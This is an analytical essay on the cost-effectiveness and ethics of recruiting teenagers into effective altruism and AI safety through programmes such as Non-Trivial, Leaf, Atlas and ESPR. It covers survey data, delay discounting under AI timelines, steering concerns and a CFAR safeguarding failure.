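In early 2023, a SPARC alum whom Atlas had turned down publicly asked why high school students needed so much money. The alum estimated the cost at $80,000 to $90,000 per fellow, including the venue and instructors. SPARC and ESPR attracted gifted students without large scholarships, and many Atlas fellows reportedly had parents who could pay for university. The alum suspected that $5,000 with no conditions would have drawn just as many good applicants.

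Several fellows replied. One cited a poll of 50 to 60 fellows, in which seven said their parents were already paying for everything, nine said they had full scholarships, and 36 said a full scholarship would help their careers or reduce their loans. The critic objected that students had an obvious incentive to answer that way. Another fellow, whose family could afford university, said the money made it possible to take a year out to work abroad, which the family probably wouldn't have paid for. Others had hardly touched their scholarships yet. A fellow who later taught at Atlas pointed out that the application included an essay on AI risk, so the size of the prize got strong students to think carefully about the subject even if they didn't win.

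Another argument for a larger scholarship was that wealthy students don't need the money, so it takes more to attract them. This makes sense if the aim is to recruit the best students rather than help the poorest, but it requires evidence that a smaller sum would have attracted weaker applicants.

Non-Trivial came up in the discussion as a programme that paid only $500, and a defender of Atlas replied that nobody knew what sort of students the $500 had attracted. But in 2026, with no automatic payment, Non-Trivial accepted its highest-scoring group so far. Evidently a programme can find teenagers who are very good at puzzles without offering $50,000 scholarships, though Atlas may have wanted other qualities as well.

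Atlas closed in November 2023. Its staff gave three reasons: funding had become harder to get, the programmes had achieved less than they had expected, and some of them thought they could do more good by working on AI safety themselves. The collapse of FTX a year earlier had removed one of its two main funders. The admission about results is more damaging because the staff had good reason to hope for better, but it leaves unclear whether the students, the teaching or the scholarships had disappointed them.

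This is weak evidence about whether Non-Trivial works, because the two programmes' costs are so different. If the critic's estimate is right, Atlas spent over thirty times as much on each fellow as Non-Trivial spent on each completed fellowship in 2026. Atlas could have had a much larger effect on each person and still been a worse use of money. The third reason applies more directly to Non-Trivial. People who can teach teenagers about AI safety can often work on it themselves, and McIntyre made the same choice when he left Non-Trivial in 2025.

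### Leaf's change of format

Leaf, Non-Trivial's sister organisation, tried several formats before settling on one. The table follows Leaf from its second residential course, which mostly repeated a small 2021 pilot, to its first large online cohort.

| Cohort | Format | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | Residential | 174 |
| Early 2023 | Online, on choosing a degree or tackling global problems | 138 |
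| Summer 2023 | Residential, with mentoring afterwards | 755 |
| Autumn 2023 | Online, for history students | 153 |
| Early 2024 | Online, on mathematics, AI or history | 1,563 |

Jamie Harris, who ran Leaf at the time, evaluated its 2023 residential course more rigorously than anything else on the list. Three months after the course, Harris and an outside researcher compared accepted applicants with those who had narrowly missed a place, adjusting for other differences. They found some positive changes, but too few to justify the expense. Harris guessed that the course had been about a third as cost-effective as the previous year's, despite a larger pool of applicants and more work on the programme. Harris then shelved residential courses indefinitely.

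The online courses did better on the measures Harris had for them. Students on the history course reported changing their university and career plans about as often as the residential students, and larger gains in interest in EA. Applications rose sharply in early 2024, helped by an alum's TikTok video with 100,000 views. The mathematics course attracted five times as many applicants as the AI course and ten times as many as the history course. That cohort cost Leaf about £30,000, or roughly £250 for each student who completed the fullest version.

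The online format was probably the better choice on cost. But Harris judged it by demand and students' own reports, while the residential course was tested against a comparison group and did not outperform it. Three months is also early to look for career effects. Non-Trivial's fellowship is online too, but it lasts longer than Leaf's courses and ends in a finished project, so neither result applies to it directly.

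Harris (2023) also asked students with places on two of the 2023 programmes whether they had heard of EA before, and reports in *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* that 63 of the 120 who replied had. Leaf itself, school and Non-Trivial were among the most common places they had heard of it. This counts modestly in Non-Trivial's favour, since it had evidently introduced some British teenagers to the movement within months of its first fellowship. It also means that the organisations sometimes reach the same people and could each claim the same future researcher as their own success.

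By winter 2026 Leaf had opened its courses to students outside the UK and replaced voluntary donations from parents with four tuition tiers, one of them free. It chose 368 students from 3,901 applicants, and 87 per cent earned certificates, compared with 68 per cent in the previous cohort. Forty-two per cent of families used the free tier, but tuition covered more than the direct cost of running the courses. Leaf still needs money for work between cohorts, such as writing the curriculum and training facilitators, and for legal and insurance costs.

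Charging fees would reduce Non-Trivial's dependence on donors, which has been its greatest weakness. Parents who pay must also think the course is good for their child, which is some evidence that it is. But they are not paying for a larger AI safety workforce, and a programme that relies on fees may come to give more weight to what parents want.

### The age at which members joined

The 2,078 people who answered the 2024 EA Survey, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, had first got involved in effective altruism at a median age of 24. The average age was 26.7, and it has risen from about 25 among people who joined in the early years to about 28 among recent recruits. Most members joined when they were older than a typical undergraduate, let alone a high school student.

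This doesn't show that teenagers are hard to recruit. Until recently, few organisations seriously tried to recruit them, and an organisation that advertises at universities will mostly find people of university age.

A more useful question is whether people who join young become as committed as those who join later. Shlegeris noticed that about two-thirds of people at a small workshop had heard of EA before they were 18. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied that this group was unrepresentative. In the 2019 EA Survey, respondents who rated their own engagement 5 out of 5 had first heard of EA at a median age of 22. Fewer than 5 per cent of all respondents had heard of it before 18.

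Eli Rose checked the data and found that people who had got involved at 18 were substantially more engaged than those who had got involved at 40, as were those who had joined between 15 and 17. Todd had also written, mistakenly, that the 18 and 40 groups were about equally engaged, which would have counted against programmes like Non-Trivial. He corrected the comment and took the new result as a point in favour of outreach to young people.

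In the corrected figures, engagement rises with the age at which people joined, peaks at about 20, and then falls gradually. Those who joined at 18 or 19 were about as engaged as those who joined at 21, and those who joined at 17 resembled those who joined at 22 or 23. Engagement was somewhat lower among people who joined at 15 or 16, but there were too few of them for a precise estimate. Moss (2021), in *EA Survey 2020*, again found a peak at about 20 the following year, both among recent recruits and among people who had joined long before.

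Non-Trivial's older participants are therefore close to the best age on this measure, and its 17-year-olds are not far from it. The survey offers almost no guidance on 14-year-olds.

Even the result for 17-year-olds may be too favourable, because the survey reaches only people who are still involved. Suppose 100 people join at 17 and 100 at 22, and five years later 20 of the first group and 60 of the second remain. If those who stayed are equally engaged, the survey will show no difference between the groups, although the older one kept three times as many people. This survivorship bias would make early recruitment look better than it is if teenagers leave more often, as Hurford and Todd both feared they would. Moss warned that dropouts could distort the comparisons and ran a separate analysis of people who had joined between 2017 and 2019, fewer of whom would have had time to leave. Younger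 people still reported more engagement, but that analysis used their current age, so it provides little evidence about high school students in particular.

The teenagers in the survey also differ from those whom Non-Trivial recruits. Someone who found EA on their own at 16 in the 2010s was probably already unusually drawn to it. A mathematics olympiad contestant who applies to Non-Trivial for the prizes may be just as able but much less interested in the movement.

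Engagement is also a poor measure of impact, although Moss found that people who rated themselves most engaged were much more likely to have led an EA group, worked for an EA organisation or pledged a tenth of their income. Todd used engagement because it was the best proxy in the survey, and suggested that it would be better to compare how often people of different ages made valuable career changes. In AI safety, the gap between engagement and impact could be large. A Non-Trivial alum who joins the security team at an AI company and never attends an EA meeting might do a great deal to prevent a disaster, but would score near the bottom of the engagement scale.

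## The arguments about how early and how hard to recruit

People who argue about programmes like Non-Trivial disagree about how early to approach students and how much pressure to apply. These are separate questions, since someone can think 16 is a fine age to learn about AI risk and still object to a programme that nudges 16-year-olds towards a career working on it.

### The case for starting at school

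In *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, Shlegeris argued that the movement had drawn the wrong lesson from brief, unselective projects such as SHIC. The best university groups pick from thousands of students and keep the ones they choose involved for months. He saw no good reason why an equally selective and equally long high school programme should do worse.

He also saw advantages in recruiting people young. Teenagers have more free time, especially between school and university, and fewer organisations compete for it. People seem to get harder to recruit with age, at least after thirty. He also suggested that younger people might be easier to win over because they have lower standards for how knowledgeable or interesting a recruiter is, which is roughly what critics mean when they call teenagers impressionable.

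Hurford thought one of the best things about hearing of EA before university was being able to choose a degree and internships with it in mind. Another commenter kept meeting members who wished they had studied something more practical. But Hurford first heard of EA halfway through university and could not say, even with hindsight, what an earlier start would have changed.

Todd doubted that the movement had much to tell schoolchildren. He thought it was good advice to go to a prestigious university, keep options open with a quantitative subject and do interesting projects, but that most people already knew this. He thought the movement was far more useful to someone choosing a cause, where some options could be over 100 times better than others by that person's own values. He conceded that four extra years to think about causes could be pretty useful. His objection therefore applies less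 to Non-Trivial than to ordinary careers talks, because participants in the Research Foundations Program spend much of their time comparing global problems.

Todd and Hurford also worried that teenagers have years in which to drift away. An organiser can talk to a university student about taking a job at an EA organisation, but can only hope that a school pupil will later find a university group. In 2023 Open Philanthropy asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. One of its grantmakers published the results in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026). A quarter put a university group among their top four influences, while 2 per cent named ESPR and 2 per cent named Atlas. ESPR is tiny compared with the university groups, so its seven mentions are respectable. The sample was ad hoc, though, and came partly from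 organisations that do this kind of recruiting.

Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the same grantmaker how he got into AI safety. He went to ESPR at 17 or 18, where he picked up ideas about ambition and clear thinking and got to know people in the community. At university he still expected to go into finance. He credits the EA group at Cambridge, a call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships with changing that. The camp seems to have mattered, but it was not enough by itself. Non-Trivial's effect on AI safety probably also depends a good deal on what its fellows find at university. The donor who commented on *2024 review, 2025 plans, and funding gap for Non-Trivial* praised the program for connecting fellows with each other before university.

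### What a delay costs

Shlegeris put a number on the disadvantage of waiting. If the same work loses a fraction *r* of its value for every year it comes later, a recruit who starts *n* years later is worth

$$(1-r)^n$$

as much as one who starts now. He compared a student in the first year of high school with one in the first year of university, a gap of four years. At 10 per cent a year, the younger student is worth 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent as much. Recruiting the younger student would then have to be about 34 per cent cheaper to break even, which he thought plausible.

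| Yearly discount | Value, four years younger | Saving needed | Value, two years younger | Saving needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 34% | 81% | 19% |
| 20% | 41% | 59% | 64% | 36% |
| 30% | 24% | 76% | 49% | 51% |

The two-year columns are fairer to many of Non-Trivial's fellows, since a 17-year-old is only about two years behind a typical undergraduate recruit.

Loss of interest could easily matter more than delay. Suppose a teenager is half as likely as an undergraduate to stay interested until they can do useful work. With a discount of 10 per cent a year over four years, the teenager's relative value falls from 66 to 33 per cent, and the programme would have to cost two-thirds less per person to be equally cost-effective. A better choice of degree would raise that value. Nobody has good estimates of either effect.

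The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, tried a fuller calculation for Atlas and three programmes for university students, measuring benefit in quality-adjusted years of AI safety research and applying a discount of 20 per cent a year. Allowing for delay, changing productivity and people leaving the field reduced Atlas's benefit from 3,100 research years to 43, a factor of about 72, and reduced that of undergraduate research stipends by a factor of about 53. The students' youth therefore lowered Atlas's benefit somewhat, but its $9 million budget did far more to lower its cost-effectiveness. In the same model, a university group costing $350,000 produced 50 research years. Many of the inputs were first guesses, and the modellers had not discussed those for Atlas with its key organisers. Non-Trivial's 2026 programmes cost about as much as that university group, so Atlas's poor result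 is weak evidence about a cheap programme for the same age group.

### If the decisive years come soon

Under a constant discount, work loses value at the same rate every year, but some people in AI safety think they are working to a deadline. Leong (2022), in *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, warned that building the movement is worth much less when timelines (estimates of how soon very capable AI will arrive) are short, because outreach takes a long time to produce results. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* (2025) argued that human safety researchers will be largely obsolete once AI can do 99 per cent of fully remote jobs. It therefore recommended that university groups favour people who could contribute within two or three years, a standard that most 16-year-olds would not meet.

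The essay cites forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo. In November 2023 Cotra's median estimate was that the 99 per cent milestone was 13 years away, or about 2036, though by January 2025 progress on longer tasks had been much faster than she expected. Kokotajlo gave a 50 per cent chance that the milestone would be reached by the end of 2027, including 38 per cent for 2025 and 2026. Those two years are now almost over, and AI still falls short of being able to do nearly all remote work.

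Even on Kokotajlo's forecast, teenagers may have time to finish a degree before the milestone. Removing 2025 and 2026 and scaling up the remaining probabilities gives a 52 per cent chance that the milestone comes after 2031, when someone who is 16 now could finish a degree, and a 71 per cent chance that it comes after 2028, when a 20-year-old could. On this crude measure, the younger person is worth 73 per cent as much as the older one, the same as for a three-year delay at Shlegeris's 10 per cent discount. The real gap is wider, because the measure counts only whether people finish in time, and the older student would also have three more years to work before the milestone.

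Some people also argue for recruiting teenagers even if short timelines are likely. One member of the movement compared it to playing to your outs, a card player's term for assuming that the cards you need will come. If governments or companies manage to slow AI down, there will be more time, and a generation of young people who care about the risks will be valuable. A first-year university student made a similar point in 2026 with invented numbers. In the student's example, rushing into AI safety work is worth 5 if timelines are short and 2 if they are medium, while building skills slowly is worth 0 if they are short and 50 if they are medium. Building skills slowly then has the higher expected value unless the chance of short timelines is above 91 per cent.

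The threshold in that example depends almost entirely on the figure of 50. Replacing it with 5 lowers the threshold to 38 per cent. To justify teenage outreach with this argument, a funder therefore has to believe that teenagers will be many times more useful in a slower world, and the record of earlier programmes gives only limited support for that.

Some teenagers start contributing before they have a degree. The prizewinner who commented on *Two positions at Non-Trivial* said the Fellowship had shown them that nothing stopped them from contributing straight away, and they were still working on AI security projects after it ended. If many fellows did this, the wait for a degree would matter much less, but most research jobs require more training than a school pupil has.

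### Informing, paying and steering

A programme can tell teenagers about a problem, pay them to look into it, or try to steer them towards a particular cause or community. These activities overlap, and Non-Trivial has done some of each.

Non-Trivial's first course set out mainly to inform. When he launched it, McIntyre (2022) said openly in *Announcing Non-trivial, an EA learning platform for teenagers* that he wanted more people to work on the world's most important problems. A high school student praised the course for "subtly teaching EA principles", which a worried parent might not see as a good thing. An adult tester answered a question about which of two people saved more lives and got the response "not quite". The tester thought the course shouldn't mark an answer wrong when the question had no clear answer, unless the aim was to impose an authority.

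The Fellowship offered money and prestige. UPRM's *$500 Scholarship Opportunity* (2024), a notice on a Puerto Rican university's website, advertised $500 for every fellow, up to $15,000 in funding and the company of olympiad medallists. The first project it listed was two olympiad contestants' algorithm for aligning AI models. Such incentives attract teenagers who have never heard of EA, and are largely meant to. A schoolteacher who ran a club about EA ideas more cautiously suggested that competitions for school pupils should offer book tokens as prizes instead of cash.

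A flat $500 gives fellows little reason to change their opinions, because they get it whatever they conclude. Prizes are more of a concern. In 2024 Non-Trivial changed its scoring so that it no longer favoured any cause, which implies that the old scoring did. Earlier fellows competing for up to $30,000 may have had a financial reason to choose one problem over another.

Steering is easiest to see in what an organisation counts as success. Leaf, which shares its leadership with Non-Trivial, reported among its winter 2026 results that 82.5 per cent of students had changed their views on the most pressing global problems. A good course on the subject should change some minds, and the figure doesn't show which way they moved. Leaf also counted about 7,000 newsletter subscriptions gathered through its application process for six partners, including 80,000 Hours and the Center for AI Safety, and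 valued them at $32,000 to $75,000. It accepted about 440 applicants, of whom 368 enrolled. Even if all 440 had signed up for all six newsletters, they would account for only 2,640 subscriptions, so most came from teenagers Leaf turned away.

### Objections about influence on minors

Commenters also argued about Shlegeris's use of the word "convert". One said it would make people uncomfortable and could damage the movement's reputation. Another found it especially dangerous in a discussion of high schoolers, given the cult-like groups that had formed in neighbouring communities. Shlegeris answered that it was standard marketing terminology. A third commenter would rather laugh at such complaints than make people hesitant about outreach. The better criticism was about the mindset behind the word. One person preferred to give people information that helps them make better decisions "by their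 own lights", and thought this was also more effective.

The ESPR alum who was uneasy about recruiting people so young thought that teenagers were especially impressionable around adults they respect. Someone replied that teenagers will absorb other values anyway, so the movement might as well share its own, carefully. Two people disagreed, one because they thought EA's values take over more of a person's life than most alternatives, and the other because they thought teenagers rarely meet such strong and deliberate influence. The second claim seems too strong, since plenty of religious families, sports academies and ambitious schools influence children deliberately. Even so, the influence of others is only a reason to let EA compete for teenagers' attention, and it doesn't excuse hiding the aim or making it awkward to disagree.

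Parents also have a say. A commenter imagined parents organising against the movement after their teenagers gave away pocket money, moved country or abandoned a career plan because of something they had read. An 18-year-old might make the same choices, but the parents would have less standing to object. The schoolteacher added that a clumsy first introduction can put off students who would have liked the ideas a few years later. Leaf charges fees, which prompts some parents to look at what their children are studying. Non-Trivial is free, so it has to work harder to inform parents.

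Shlegeris himself worried that early recruits would stop doing mathematics for fun because AI safety seemed more important, and that this would make them worse thinkers. A former organiser at Yale thought a curriculum could guard against this by teaching the value of other interests. Non-Trivial's fellows can work on other problems, such as dengue or plant diseases, which probably protects them better than such lessons would.

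Distress is harder to prevent through program design. *The short timelines strategy* warned that university students might struggle to cope with academic pressure while fearing that they and everyone they love will die soon, and suggested that emotional support could become a group's most important job. Shlegeris suspected that younger people were more easily disoriented by thinking about AI risk. A 15-year-old taking an online course alone at home may also have nobody nearby who understands the worry.

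One young member of the movement has described something similar. The writer found EA while struggling with what life would look like after school, and joining a community of people doing something impactful seemed an obvious step. EA quickly became part of the writer's identity. The writer now warns programmes for under-18s about a "passive prescriptivism", in which students absorb a worldview as a set of instructions even though nobody gives orders. The writer thought that talking about worldviews more descriptively might have been better for their mental health, which discussions of AI safety had probably harmed more than EA in general had. The writer also feared that young members treat prominent figures as celebrities.

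This is one person's experience, which the writer calls anecdotal. The writer names Leaf and Non-Trivial as the main programmes for this age group but accuses neither of causing harm, and praises Non-Trivial for explaining its relationship to EA on its website. The concern about celebrities is somewhat relevant to the Fellowship, whose 2024 participants rated sessions with speakers such as Singer and Bengio among its most useful parts.

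### The safeguarding failure at ESPR

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) helped run ESPR in 2017 and let a man assist at the camp. Former partners later accused him of abuse, and CFAR called the allegations credible in a public account of its mistakes. Its staff had not heard the allegations at the time of the camp, but many already found him manipulative and dismissive of ordinary ethical norms.

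During the camp he invited a student, a minor, to leave early and join him at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. He had first persuaded a CFAR employee to ask the camp director for permission. Other staff intervened, but the student had already decided not to go. The student does not feel harmed, and CFAR believes that no student was. CFAR kept the man away from later youth programmes but did not ban him from its other events. In April 2018 its leaders followed a panel's advice against a ban, and they recognised how badly they had handled the matter only when the allegations became public that September. They then told the students and their parents.

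CFAR blamed the little time its staff had spent vetting volunteers and its lack of procedures that would still work when someone was manipulating the people in charge. It later stopped running programmes for minors.

Non-Trivial's programmes are online, so nobody can take a student away from a camp. But adults still mentor minors, and because participants are aged 14 to 20, children and adults share a chat server. In 2024 Non-Trivial carried out new risk assessments, which its lawyers reviewed.

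Effective altruism has no regulator for programmes aimed at school students. In 2021 the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's groups and events, asked anyone running or planning one to tell its community health team, which could offer advice and introductions. The team thought that outreach to school students might be very promising, and that the risks were worth tracking but would not normally justify significantly delaying or shrinking a project. It has since warned that it may have limited capacity to advise. Because contacting the team has always been voluntary, the service does little to stop careless organisers, though it is useful to those who take care.

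### Non-Trivial's answer

In 2023 Non-Trivial's mission was to build a community to work on existential risks, so it had an obvious reason to want fellows to agree with it. In 2024 staff reviewed what Non-Trivial calls intellectual autonomy, which means participants forming their own views, particularly about ideas associated with EA. They rewrote the worksheets and curriculum, added more criticism of EA, and held events and online discussions about that criticism. They also made the prize scoring neutral between causes.

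These are sensible changes, and the new scoring is probably the most important because it removed a reward for agreeing. Non-Trivial planned to track progress by asking participants whether they "felt empowered to choose the problem" they researched, but a student who has absorbed the staff's priorities will feel just as free as one who has thought them through and rejected them. It would be more informative to record what fellows consider important before and after the programme, and to check whether sceptics do as well in the judging as everyone else.

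In 2026 Non-Trivial stated that nobody had reported harm "tied to content, ideology, or interpersonal dynamics" during that year's Research Foundations Program, on its feedback forms or anonymously. This is reassuring about common, obvious problems. If all 417 people who finished had answered, zero reports would make it unlikely that more than about 1 in 140 had a harm they would report. That estimate excludes the 115 people who did not finish, and someone who had a bad time is more likely to be among them. Participants who hoped for a place on the Fellowship also had a reason not to report harm, at least on forms that included their names.

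Feedback forms also miss harm that students don't recognise or that appears later. A student who has built an identity around EA may consider it the best thing that ever happened to them, then see it differently at 22. The ESPR student did not feel harmed either, so a form might well have recorded nothing about one of the most serious safeguarding failures in this kind of outreach. Having staff watch for warning signs and surveying students again some years later would catch more.

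### Neutral judging and interested funders

Non-Trivial's backers have always favoured some causes over others. In *Non-Trivial — Fellowship Program* (2023), Open Philanthropy classed its support as a way to build the community working on catastrophic risks. Four of the eight special-prize sponsors listed in *Meet the next generation of high impact leaders and researchers* work on AI. In 2026 Non-Trivial and Leaf invited EA and AI safety organisations to come to them when recruiting, and said they had already made more than 1,500 targeted referrals that year.

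Facilitators can still help a fellow with a plant disease project as carefully as they would with one on AI. Non-Trivial can teach and judge fairly while being much less neutral in the speakers, prizes and jobs it presents to fellows. Universities let banks sponsor prizes and recruit on campus, and students mostly understand why the banks are there. A 14-year-old may not understand why funders support Non-Trivial, so it should state plainly on its application page who pays for the programme and what they hope to get from it.

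Giving fellows real freedom to choose their problems also raises costs for a funder who cares only about AI safety. If half choose other problems, that funder pays twice as much for each fellow who works on AI. Pushing fellows harder toward AI would lower that cost on paper, but Hurford worries that good students endorse what adults want to hear, which suggests that some of the extra recruits would leave AI safety by the end of their degrees.
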